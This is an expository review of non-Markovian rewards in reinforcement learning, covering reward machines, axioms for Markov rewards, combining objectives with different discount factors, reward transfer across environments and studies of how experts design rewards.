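*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) introduces QR-Max, which avoids the repetition by learning the two factors of the product separately. QR-Max builds on R-Max, an algorithm that counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Until the count reaches a threshold, R-Max treats the action as leading to the best possible outcome, so the agent tries it. QR-Max keeps one set of counts for how the environment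 responds to actions and another for how the memory changes, so whatever the robot learns about moving while dry also applies while it is wet.

With $|S|$ states, $|M|$ memory states and $|A|$ actions, R-Max has to learn $|S||M||A|$ combinations, while QR-Max has to learn $|S||A| + |S||M|$. For each combination, Trapasso and colleagues use a threshold of 39 tries for the environment and one for the memory, since the automaton always responds the same way. In the 25-tile gridworld with four memory states, QR-Max would need up to 4,000 informative tries, and R-Max with the same threshold of 39 would need up to 15,600. With ten independent bits of memory, QR-Max would need up to 29,500 and R-Max up to about 4 million.

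If the designer supplies the reward machine, the robot can also share experience across memory states. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, explain how QRM, an algorithm by Toro Icarte and colleagues, does this. After each real step, QRM uses the machine to calculate the reward and next memory state that would have followed from every possible memory state, and it updates the action values for all of them. When the robot takes a step while dry, it also learns what the same step would have been worth while wet.

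Trapasso and colleagues tested these methods on grids where moves sometimes go wrong. The table shows the number of steps, averaged over ten runs, before the learned policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one. QR-MaxRM is a version of QR-Max that receives the machine and uses it to share experience as QRM does.

| Task | R-Max | QRM | QR-Max | QR-MaxRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a letter and a coffee, deliver both (10 × 10) | 49,759 | 162,040 | 14,483 | 4,150 |
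| Office with walls and fragile ornaments (12 × 9) | 272,080 | 225,140 | 24,222 | 3,125 |
| Maze with two coffee machines (15 × 15) | 82,000 | 9,910,340 | 20,150 | 5,630 |

Trapasso and colleagues describe their approach, QR-Max, as one to two orders of magnitude more efficient than the alternatives. It is only about 3 to 11 times faster than R-Max, the most similar alternative, but between 12 and 87 times faster when the agent also has the machine.

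Sharing experience doesn't guarantee fast learning either, since QRM was slower than R-Max on two of the three tasks. In the maze, coffee from the nearer machine was worth 1 and coffee from the better machine was worth 1,000, but QRM spent most of its training on the nearer one because it didn't explore enough. Knowing how to update the memory doesn't fix this problem.

QR-Max reduces the amount of experience the agent needs, but the agent still has to plan for every combination of tile, memory state and action. Thirty independent bits would still be too many. The agent also has to observe its current memory state. Trapasso and colleagues note that if it can't, the problem becomes partially observable, the setting where Pineau and colleagues first described the curse of history.

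### Counting and retracing

A finite automaton can count only up to a fixed limit. Suppose a robot has to return exactly as many cups as it took from a kitchen. If it never takes more than 20, 21 memory states are enough to record how many are still missing. If there is no upper limit, no finite number of memory states is enough.

A pushdown reward machine solves this by adding a stack of symbols, of which the machine can read and remove only the top one. The machine adds a symbol for each cup the robot takes and removes one for each cup it returns, so the stack is empty when every cup is back. The expanded state space is infinite in principle, but in an episode of 100 steps the count can't exceed 100. The memory needed for counting therefore grows in proportion to the length of the episode, which is much slower than exponential growth.

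Some tasks require the whole history. A robot that must return by exactly the route it came has to store every move, and with four possible moves there are $4^n$ routes of length $n$. If it stores the moves on a stack, it can choose each return move by removing the top entry and reversing it. A learner that treats each possible stack as a separate state has exponentially more states to learn as the route gets longer. It has only a handful of cases to learn if it uses just the top entry and whether the robot is on its way out or back.

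### Learning what to remember

So far somebody has known which facts matter. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, consider an agent that has to discover them from ratings. An evaluator watches a whole trajectory and gives it one number, $G$. A neural network reads the trajectory step by step, carries a hidden memory forward and predicts a reward at each step. Training adjusts the network until the predicted rewards add up to the ratings, by minimising

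$$\sum_i \Big( G_i - \sum_t R(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}, m_{i,t+1}) \Big)^2.$$

The ratings don't reveal the memory or the individual rewards, so the network has to work out both.

The four test tasks all involve reaching a treasure zone, and the state contains only the agent's position. In the first, the treasure is worthless unless the agent has already collected a key. In the second, it is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. In the third, it turns from harmful to valuable halfway through the episode, and in the fourth, it moves from side to side. Early and colleagues trained several networks on 5,000 trajectories for each task. On the charging task, a network without memory had a mean squared error of 7.8 in its predicted returns, compared with 0.125 for the best network with memory.

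They then used the learned rewards and memories to train agents, which performed almost as well as agents given the true ones. Agents given the true reward but no memory did very badly. So a correct reward is not enough if the agent can't tell which situation it is in.

These results come from favourable conditions. A program generated the ratings, and Early and colleagues limited the hidden memory to two numbers because they already knew that two would be enough. The learned memory can also contain information irrelevant to the task. On the key task, it separated trajectories not only by whether the agent had the key but also by where the agent had started.

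Human ratings would raise a further difficulty, because people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end. A holiday's rating may therefore depend on the order of events, even if the traveller enjoyed each day independently of the others. In the mathematics of Early and colleagues, a memory in the evaluator is equivalent to a memory of events in the environment. A network that fits the ratings well may therefore have learned the evaluator's biases along with the task, and we can't separate the two by looking at how well it fits.

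An agent can also build a machine from the results of its own experiments. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020), the agent acts on this machine until it receives a reward that the machine didn't predict, and then revises the machine.

Noisy rewards make it harder for an agent to infer the machine, because the agent may treat random variation in reward as evidence that the reward depends on past events. Noise matters little when the designer supplies the machine, because Q-learning averages it out. In an example from Corazza and colleagues, an agent picks up equipment, mines gold or platinum and sells it at a market where prices vary. If the same sequence of events earns 0.95 one day and 1 the next, no machine with fixed outputs fits both. If the sequences all differ slightly, a machine can fit them, but only by adding memory states to account for every change in price.

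Their solution, the stochastic reward machine, outputs a probability distribution over rewards instead of a fixed number. The agent looks for the smallest machine whose average rewards all lie within a known distance of the rewards it has observed. In tests on the mining task and on a farming cycle, the agent learned the best behaviour. An earlier method that ignored noise inferred larger and larger machines until it ran out of time. The new method fails if noise can hide a real difference between rewards. For example, it might not separate a reward that varies between 0.1 and 0.2 from one that varies between 0 and 1, although their averages are 0.15 and 0.5.

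Corazza and colleagues also compared their method with a standard deep learner that received the last 200 events as input. The deep learner still had to work out which of those events mattered, and it did much worse.

### Data that cannot settle the question

Sometimes no amount of data reveals what to remember. Suppose a robot always dries itself after wading, so it never charges while wet. Its records contain plenty of water, drying tiles and chargers, and it is often wet. But the records can't show whether charging while wet earns nothing or water makes no difference, because both explanations predict the same rewards for everything the robot has done.

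Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove that in such cases the relative odds of the two explanations do not change, however much data the same policy produces. This can happen even if the policy visits every memory state. Their example is a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery, and so never finds out whether lateness on that route persists.

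Murjani and Patel also provide an algorithm that detects the problem. It runs the two candidate automata side by side and checks whether the policy can reach a point where they give different results for an action it might take. Its results matched those of an exhaustive check on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried. In three of their four test environments, the data couldn't distinguish between the candidates, and the algorithm identified an experiment that would. But someone has to write down the two candidates first, and Murjani and Patel leave open how to do the same for a whole class of possible automata. The experiment may also be undesirable, as in the gridworld, where it requires putting a wet robot on a charger.

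Demonstrations offer a different kind of evidence, because a person who detours to a drying tile probably has a reason, even if nobody shows the robot what happens without the detour. Using this evidence can take a lot of computation, however. According to *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019), the obvious way to extend a standard inference method to history-dependent rewards takes time exponential in the length of the episode.

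*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) starts from the problem that there may be too many candidates to search, even when each one is small. An automaton with four memory states that reads five types of tile has 20 transitions, and each can lead to any of the four states. That gives $4^{20}$ possible automata, although many differ only in how they number their states. Compact memory keeps the state space from growing exponentially, but a robot that doesn't know the rule still has to search a set of automata that grows exponentially with the number of transitions.

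### What remains of the objection

A designer who knows which facts matter can usually keep the memory small, but the reward then conveys little of the task. In the gridworld, the reward is 1 for a single transition and 0 for everything else, while the rule about water and drying is in the automaton and the labels that identify the tiles. This fully solves the problem for an engineer who only wants to train the robot, but someone who wants to know what the robot is supposed to do has to read the automaton.

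Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues considered a harder case, in which the robot has to infer the rule. A single state space that works for every candidate rule then has to include the memory each one needs. State augmentation can't solve this problem by itself, because the robot also has to infer which memory is the right one.

The same difficulty arises without numerical rewards. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe an earlier method that infers temporal-logic formulas by building the product of the environment and an automaton, and is slow even with two states and two actions. Their own method avoids building the product during inference. For each candidate rule, it needs only the probability that the demonstrator satisfies the rule and the probability that random actions would. But after the robot has inferred the drying rule, it still has to keep track of whether it is wet to follow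 the rule.

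## Under what conditions is a single Markov reward enough?

Some goals need a larger state, but that leaves open which goals a Markov reward can express once the state is settled. Bowling and colleagues show that some Markov reward represents a designer's preferences exactly if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. This is the best formal case for the reward hypothesis, since it replaces a dispute about whether rewards suffice with conditions that one can check against a particular goal.

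### From whole histories to single steps

The preferences rank finite histories and gambles between them. One policy ranks above another if, from some length onwards, the histories it produces are always preferred. This definition covers tasks that end, tasks with discounting, and tasks judged by average reward.

The first four axioms are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which give every history $h$ a value $u(h)$. They are already enough to guarantee a reward of some kind. After each step $t$, the designer can simply pay the agent the change in value:

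$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by the step $t$. These rewards add up to the value of the whole history, but each may depend on everything before it. Bowling and colleagues point out that they may be impossible to compute with limited memory.

A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. It compares how strongly someone prefers one history to another, and gambles make such comparisons possible. If a person prefers $A$ to $B$ by exactly as much as she prefers $C$ to $D$, she is indifferent between a fair coin toss for $A$ or $D$ and a fair coin toss for $B$ or $C$. Weighted coins express unequal strengths in the same way. The axiom requires that for every step $t$ there is a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

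$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

where $\sim$ means indifference. In words, putting the step $t$ in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by $\gamma(t)$. If $A$ is worth 10, $B$ is worth 4 and $\gamma(t)$ is 0.5, then $A$ is ahead by 6 without the step and by 3 after it.

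The theorem follows quickly. Let $B$ be the empty history, with a value of 0, and call the value of the step alone $r(t)$. The axiom then reduces to

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

which is a discounted sum of Markov rewards.

The drying rule violates the fifth axiom. If the robot is dry, the designer is indifferent between it going straight to the charger and crossing a drying tile first. If the robot has just stepped in water, only the second route is acceptable. No discount can turn the indifference into a preference, because multiplying a difference of zero by $\gamma(t)$ still gives zero. Under the axiom, an earlier step can weaken or erase a preference between two futures but can't reverse it. The two-state task from Abel and colleagues, in which the agent must use each action once, fails because the designer wants action 2 after action 1 and action 1 after action 2.

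In Bowling and colleagues' framework, the designer's observations can include the state of an automaton. If those observations include whether the robot is wet, the drying rule no longer has to violate the fifth axiom. So whether a goal satisfies that axiom depends partly on how the designer describes events.

### Goals that fail the older axioms

More memory doesn't help when a goal violates one of the first four axioms. Suppose the delivery robot may scuff the wall on no more than one trip in twenty. It earns more by taking the corridor than the detour, but it scuffs the wall on one corridor trip in five. Always taking the corridor would break the limit, so the designer prefers the detour. Now suppose the robot already takes the detour on three trips out of four, and she chooses the route only for the remaining trip. If she chooses the corridor, the robot just meets the limit and earns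 more than with detours alone, so she prefers the corridor. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with a different example, and show that constraints can also violate continuity.

Completeness requires the designer to compare any two outcomes. She may be indifferent between them, but she can't regard them as incomparable, the way some philosophers regard justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* stresses that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to fit all five axioms, whether or not they suit it.

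Bowling and colleagues also discuss an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the designer penalises variance heavily enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first result, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom and propose adding the first result to the state. A reward can then produce the right behaviour, but it still can't reproduce the designer's whole ranking. With a penalty of 3 per unit of variance, an even chance of 0 or 1 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0. The gamble therefore ranks below both of its possible results, which violates independence.

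### Other axioms for the same purpose

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already proved a similar theorem with a simpler condition called memorylessness. Under this condition, the trajectory so far never changes which of two futures the designer prefers. Their running example has two forks with a single state in between. The condition fails if the designer wants the robot to go left at the second fork only when it went left at the first.

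Representing memoryless preferences takes two numbers per transition, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is essentially their fifth axiom with discounts above 1 allowed. Shakerinava and colleagues show that if a designer also drops continuity, each reward becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, and each multiplier becomes a matrix.

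A plain sum of rewards, with no multiplier, requires additivity, a stronger condition. Suppose one careless delivery halves the value of everything a robot delivers afterwards, because customers trust it less. Two more parcels are still better than one, so the preference is memoryless. But the second parcel now adds only half as much value as it would have before, which violates additivity. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh recover ordinary discounting by giving the task a chance of ending at each step, which is 10% for a discount factor of 0.9.

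Under their strongest condition, path-obliviousness, only the start and end of a trajectory matter, so its value is the difference between two numbers, one for each end. They suggest that chess and tennis fit this condition and that figure skating and diving don't. The gridworld doesn't fit it either, because a robot that crosses lava can finish on the same charger as one that goes around it.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, ranks pairs made up of a starting state and a policy, and adds three conditions to the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms:

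- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies that produce the same behaviour are equally good. A designer who cares what the agent would do in a state it can never reach violates this.
- Dynamic consistency: today's ranking of tomorrow's plans agrees with tomorrow's ranking. Someone who resolves at night to get up at six, and at six prefers to stay in bed, violates it.
- Horizon continuity: following a policy for longer and longer before switching to another brings the value ever closer to that of following the first policy forever. Suppose a robot must charge eventually but is in no hurry. Waiting a thousand steps and then charging is worth 1, and so is waiting a million steps, but waiting forever is worth 0.

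Pitis also assumes that preferences between these pairs don't depend on the history. He explains how to make this true by grouping histories that end in the same state and lead to the same preferences about what to do next, then treating each group as a state. Under the drying rule, this splits a junction into a wet and a dry version. But there may be uncountably many groups even if the environment has finitely many states.

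Pitis's discount can depend on the state and action, and can even exceed 1. Suppose a robot can follow either of two plans after opening a gate. Once the gate is open, the plans are worth 10 and 4. Before it is open, opening it and then following each plan is worth 14 and 5. The difference between the plans is 9 before the gate is open and 6 after, so the discount for opening it is 9/6, or 1.5. Earlier economists ruled out discounts above 1 by imagining the same step repeated forever, which would make values grow without limit. Pitis replies that nobody needs a preference about impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which a player repeats the same pawn move forever. Horizon continuity still requires discounting in the long run.

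None of these theorems yields the fixed discount factor that most reinforcement learning uses. Pitis gives an example of an agent that walks forever along a cliff on one of three paths and can jump down but not climb back. The designer assigns the low, middle and high paths values of 100, 0 and 50, and also assigns values to several routes that switch between them. These values satisfy all his axioms, but no fixed discount factor fits them. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that gives the best plans their correct values gives two of the paths values of −30 and −20, which ranks them in the wrong order.

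### Work, play and two discount factors

The discussion so far has covered only one set of preferences. Pitis later asked what happens when an agent combines several sets, each of which a Markov reward can represent. This question involves both the common-currency and Markov-state problems.

In his example, an agent either works or plays each day. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, because the agent cares much less about playing tomorrow than about playing today. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9, since its benefits come later anyway. Both objectives use the same unit, and the agent adds them.

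| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. The next day, the agent faces the same table and again prefers to play for one day and then work. It puts work off every day and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

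Today, the agent would rather work tomorrow than play again (3.20 versus 3.18), but when tomorrow comes, it would rather play than work (3.20 versus 3.00). This violates dynamic consistency, although neither objective violates it alone. A single Markov reward would remove the inconsistency, but it couldn't make "play once, then work" the only best plan. The agent is in the same state every day, so some policy that always takes the same action would be at least as good.

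### Why the discount factors have to be equal

Pitis proves that this difficulty is general. Suppose each objective satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and their discount factors may differ. We want the combined preference to satisfy the same axioms, to be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is, and to give every objective some influence. No method of combination meets all these conditions for every set of objectives if there are at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two.

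The proof compares two plans that start tomorrow, after the agent has taken the same action today. Let $D_p$ be the difference between the plans in value from play, measured tomorrow, and let $D_w$ be the difference in value from work. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum, so today the plans differ by

$$w_p\gamma_p D_p + w_w\gamma_w D_w.$$

Dynamic consistency gives the combined preference a discount factor of its own, $\gamma_\Sigma$. The difference today must therefore also equal tomorrow's combined difference multiplied by that factor:

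$$\gamma_\Sigma\,(w_p D_p + w_w D_w).$$

The two expressions must be equal for every pair of plans. The plan "play once, then work" is worth 0.5 in play and 2.7 in work. A fair coin toss between playing every day and working every day is also worth 0.5 in play, but only 1.5 in work. Since $D_p$ is 0 for this pair, the expressions are equal only if $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 0.9.

If the coin is instead weighted so that working every day comes up nine times in ten, both options are worth 2.7 in work, but they are worth 0.5 and 0.1 in play. $D_w$ is then 0, and the expressions agree only if $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 0.5. The earlier coin required a different value, so no single $\gamma_\Sigma$ works for both.

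The general proof works in the same way. It mixes two policies until the mixture and a third policy are equally good under one objective but not under the other, then repeats this with the objectives swapped. It shows that every objective must have the same discount factor as the combination. A designer can therefore settle on a common unit, choose the weights carefully and start from two good Markov rewards, and still need a non-Markovian reward for their combination.

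### One extra number per objective

The proof uses the same weights today and tomorrow. Pitis's remedy is to let them change with the history. The two expressions then agree if each objective's weight tomorrow is its weight today multiplied by $\gamma_i/\gamma_\Sigma$. The agent can keep track of this by adding one number $y_i$ to the state for each objective. Every $y_i$ starts at 1, and after each step the agent updates it:

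$$y_i \leftarrow y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}$$

The reward at each step is the sum of the original rewards, each multiplied by its initial weight and its current $y_i$. In the example, the initial weights are 1. Setting $\gamma_\Sigma$ to 1 gives the following values.

| Day | $y$ for play | $y$ for work | Reward for playing | Reward for working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
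| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |

Today's choice doesn't affect what the agent can do later, so the agent takes the larger reward each day. It plays on the first day and works from then on, for a total of 0.5 + 0.27 + 0.243 + … = 3.20. The reward is now Markov on the extended state, and the plan that is best on the first day is still best on the second.

The theorem does not fix the value of $\gamma_\Sigma$. Setting it to 0.9 instead of 1 makes the rewards on the second day about 0.28 for playing and 0.3 for working. The agent still makes the same choice, because only the ratio between the weights matters here. Pitis considers the choice of $\gamma_\Sigma$ a normative question, because it affects how values compare across different histories. He warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

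One number per objective is far less than a full history, but each number can take infinitely many values. When the discount factors are constant, as here, the numbers depend only on how many days have passed, so the agent must track the date but not whether it has played. But a learner that treats every date as a separate state would never see the same state twice. In this example, one bit marking whether it is the first day is enough to produce the right behaviour, though not to preserve the exact values of all other plans.

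### Three replies

The simplest reply is to give all objectives the same discount factor, and Pitis agrees that a Markov combination is then possible. Skalse and Abate's result about weighted sums also assumes a shared, fixed discount. Sharing a discount is reasonable for scuffs and parcels on the same trip, but in the work-and-play example it changes the agent's preferences. If both discount factors are 0.9, playing every day is worth 5 and working every day is worth 3, so the agent never works. If the designer also cuts the reward for play to 0.1, so that playing every day is again worth 1, the agent never plays. Pitis notes that research on merging tasks, including that of Haarnoja and colleagues, has assumed equal time preferences without justifying it.

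Another reply is that there may be a correct time preference, which the designer could impose on every objective. Pitis raises the possibility of such an "objective" time preference but leaves it unresolved. Harsanyi's theorem already requires everyone to use the same probabilities, and a designer can defend replacing mistaken probabilities with better ones. The analogy between probabilities and time preferences seems weak, though, because evidence can settle a disagreement about how often wolves appear. In another of Pitis's examples, Alice and her husband Bob share a household robot. If Alice cares more than Bob about next year, it's harder to see what would settle their disagreement.

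The most serious objection is to dynamic consistency itself. After ten days, the factor for play has fallen to about 0.001 and the factor for work to about 0.35. The agent will almost never play again, whatever anyone wants by then, because the first day's preferences still determine what it does. Economists call this a first-period dictatorship. Pitis considers it a strong reason not to let dynamic consistency determine policy over long periods, especially if later generations inherit the agent.

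He suggests two compromises. The agent could reset its factors every $N$ steps, in which case it would play once every $N$ days. Or it could gradually replace old preferences with current ones, which he calls historical discounting:

$$y_i \leftarrow \eta\, y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma} + (1-\eta)\,w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight that the current generation would choose, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, controls how long old preferences last. Pitis tests the rule on an agent whose taste for daily play gives way, over ten days, to a taste for playing once every ten days. With $\eta = 1$, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the standards of the first day. With $\eta = 0.9$, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. With $\eta = 0$, it plays for the first five days, and the value falls to 2.635. Choosing $\eta = 0.9$ over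 $\eta = 1$ therefore loses only about 3% of the value by first-day standards and still lets later preferences count, though the designer also has to choose $\eta$.

### A reward that exists and a reward someone can write

Even when some reward provably represents a preference, a person may not be able to write it down. Bowling and colleagues come closest to solving this problem, with an algorithm that constructs the reward and the discount from the designer's comparisons. The designer ranks every step taken once and every step taken twice in a row. For each of these, the algorithm then searches for the odds at which the designer is indifferent between it and a gamble on the best and worst outcomes. For example, if playing once is worth 0.5 and playing twice is worth 0.75, the second time adds half as much as the first, so the discount factor for play is 0.5.

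For a grid with 25 tiles and four actions, the ranking alone takes roughly 1,500 comparisons. A patient designer could manage that, but many of the comparisons would involve impossible sequences, such as a robot successfully moving north from one tile and then moving north from the same tile again without having gone back. Pitis thinks nobody needs a preference about such sequences. The method also assumes that the designer's answers satisfy all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues respond to psychological evidence of human irrationality by separating how people behave from how they express their goals, but here the designer expresses her goals by answering questions, which is also behaviour.

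In his 2019 paper, Pitis gives a formula that works for any fixed discount factor $\gamma$ below 1:

$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U^*(s')]$$

Here $U^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the best policy, and $U^*(s')$ is the value of following that policy from the next state. The reward makes the best policy optimal, though it may rank worse policies incorrectly, as in the cliff example. To use the formula, the designer must already know how well the best policy would do from every state. Pitis also concedes that people have no obvious way to express preferences between his pairs of states and policies.

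Skalse and Abate say that all three sets of axioms are difficult to use in practice. They give the example of a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, so each state corresponds to a single history. A designer can then write a Markov reward for any attitude to risk, but only if she knows the environment in detail.

The whole procedure determines a designer's reward only up to a positive scale factor, so two designers who complete it separately still lack a common currency.

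## Does a reward convey the same task in another environment or to another learner?

A designer may want to reuse a reward on another map or with a different learning algorithm. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that small changes in the environment can break it. In a version of their gridworld without water or drying tiles, the task was to reach a charger without touching lava. They learned a reward from demonstrations using maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that explains the demonstrated behaviour while assuming as little else as possible. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot maximising this reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed one charging tile and changed nothing else, the best route under the same reward led through lava to another charger, although a safe route existed.

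### How a missing charger leads to lava

For example, suppose a charger gives 10 and ends the episode, a lava tile gives −2, and any other tile gives 0. The near charger is three moves away. The far charger is four moves away if the robot crosses a lava tile on its second move, and eight moves away if it goes around. With a discount factor of 0.69, the lava route has a return of −2 × 0.69 + 10 × 0.69³, or about 1.9.

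| Route | Return | Lava penalty of 5 instead of 2 | Discount factor of 0.31 instead of 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near charger | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Far charger, through lava | 1.9 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Far charger, around lava | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.003 |

The robot goes to the near charger when both chargers are on the map, but crosses the lava to reach the far one when the near charger is removed. Going around the lava would delay recharging by four moves and lower the charger's discounted value from 3.3 to 0.7, a loss of 2.6, whereas crossing the lava subtracts only 1.4. The reward therefore sets an exchange rate between lava and delay, but this rate affects the robot's choice only once the near charger is gone. On the first map, the near charger is the best choice even if lava carries no penalty, so we can't infer from the best route there how large the penalty should be.

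On the second map, the robot goes around the lava if the penalty is above about 3.7, or if the penalty stays at 2 and the discount factor is raised above about 0.94. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that other discount factors would fix their example, but object that somebody would have to find them, which defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically.

In this simplified version, one reward works on every map. Once the robot enters lava, the charger is at least one move away, so reaching it is worth at most 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. If moves never fail, a lava penalty above 6.9 means that going through lava is never worthwhile. The failure therefore shows only that good behaviour on one map is weak evidence of having found a suitable reward. If the robot can slip, even this penalty only determines how much delay the robot should accept to reduce its risk of touching lava.

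The 2018 paper uses 0.69 as the discount factor, but in his thesis Vazquez-Chanlatte describes the same example as one in which the episode ends at any point with probability 0.69. That would make the discount factor 0.31, the chance of continuing. The thesis wording may be a slip, but the difference can matter. With a discount factor of 0.31, the far charger is worth so little that the robot no longer accepts the lava penalty to reach it sooner, as the last column of the table shows.

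The thesis also points out that two agents can rank behaviours differently because they model the world differently, for example by dividing time into longer or shorter steps. Suppose a second robot has the same map, tile rewards and discount factor of 0.69 per time step, but takes three time steps to cross each tile. Its discount factor per tile is then about 0.33, so it goes around the lava, unlike the first robot.

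### One reward for several environments

Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. Their proof uses two environments with the same three states and two actions. From the starting state, either action takes the agent to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. After that, in the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it between states 1 and 2. In the second environment, the two actions have the opposite effects.

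The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first environment, this behaviour brings the agent to state 1 and keeps it there, so a reward of 1 for state 1 and −1 for state 2 expresses the task. In the second environment, the same behaviour keeps the agent in state 2, so the rewards must be swapped, and no reward that depends only on the state works in both environments.

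Abel and colleagues limit their proof to such rewards but suspect that similar cases exist when rewards can also depend on actions. In their own example, a reward of 1 for each correct action expresses the task in both environments, so it isn't such a case, but one is easy to construct. Suppose a robot works in either the kitchen or the hall each day, and each room has one rule. The designer ranks a robot that follows both rules above any other, and considers breaking only the kitchen rule exactly as bad as breaking only the hall rule. Let $k$ and $h$ be the penalties for breaking the kitchen rule and the hall rule on one day.

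Suppose a designer wants a robot that breaks only the kitchen's rule to rank equally with one that breaks only the other room's rule, whatever building they work in. She could reasonably want this if she cares about which rules a robot has learned rather than how often it breaks them. Let $k$ and $h$ be the penalties for each day a robot breaks the rule in the kitchen and in the other room. If the robot spends half its days in each room, equal ranking requires $0.5k = 0.5h$. If it spends nine days out of ten in the kitchen, equal ranking requires $0.9k = 0.1h$. Both equations hold only if $k$ and $h$ are zero, and then the robot loses nothing by breaking the rules.

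Abel and colleagues also explain how to find a reward shared by several environments with the same states and actions, when one exists. They combine the conditions from each environment's linear program into a single program, which can still be solved in polynomial time.

For the two lava maps, the same approach would require a penalty above 3.7, since the first map allows any penalty. A penalty of 4 would satisfy every condition, but it could fail on a third map. If the robot starts beside a lava tile with a charger just beyond it, crossing the lava has a return of −4 + 6.9 = 2.9, which is higher than the return from an eight-move detour. Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer has to know precisely which environment the agent will inhabit. That conclusion is too strong for tasks like this one, where a large enough penalty works on every map, but their program gives no guarantee for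 environments the designer leaves out.

### Tuning a reward to one learner

So far we have assumed that the agent finds the best policy for its reward. Real learning algorithms often don't, and designers commonly adjust a reward until one algorithm behaves well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

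They then tested whether a reward that works well for one learner also works well for another. In their gridworld, Hungry Thirsty, food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

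Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such reward functions, ten times each, and ranked the functions by the agents' total scores during training. They repeated this with different discount factors and with different learning rates, which control how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was between 0.04 and 0.12 for the three pairs of discount factors, and 0.11 for the two learning rates. A smaller test compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions written by experts. Tau was 0.25 for one pair of algorithms and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five.

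These numbers measure more than whether a reward conveys the task. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, as in the lava example, but changing the learning rate or the algorithm doesn't. Because each score is a total over all of training, a reward that leads to the right behaviour slowly can rank below one that leads to mediocre behaviour quickly. Some of the disagreement between rankings may be noise, since each score is averaged over only ten runs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that learners need different help than that the same reward gives them different tasks. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the chosen algorithm learn.

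### What experts write

Booth and colleagues' study of 30 people separates these two functions more clearly. The participants, 17 of them doctoral students, came from four US research universities, and all had experience with reinforcement learning or had taken an in-depth course on it. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the Hungry Thirsty task, and the designers of the ten best agents received a bonus. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were.

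Booth and colleagues tested the submitted rewards with value iteration, which computes a nearly optimal policy from a complete description of the environment. A good reward therefore couldn't fail because of a slow learner. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Overall, 53% of the participants failed to encode the task.

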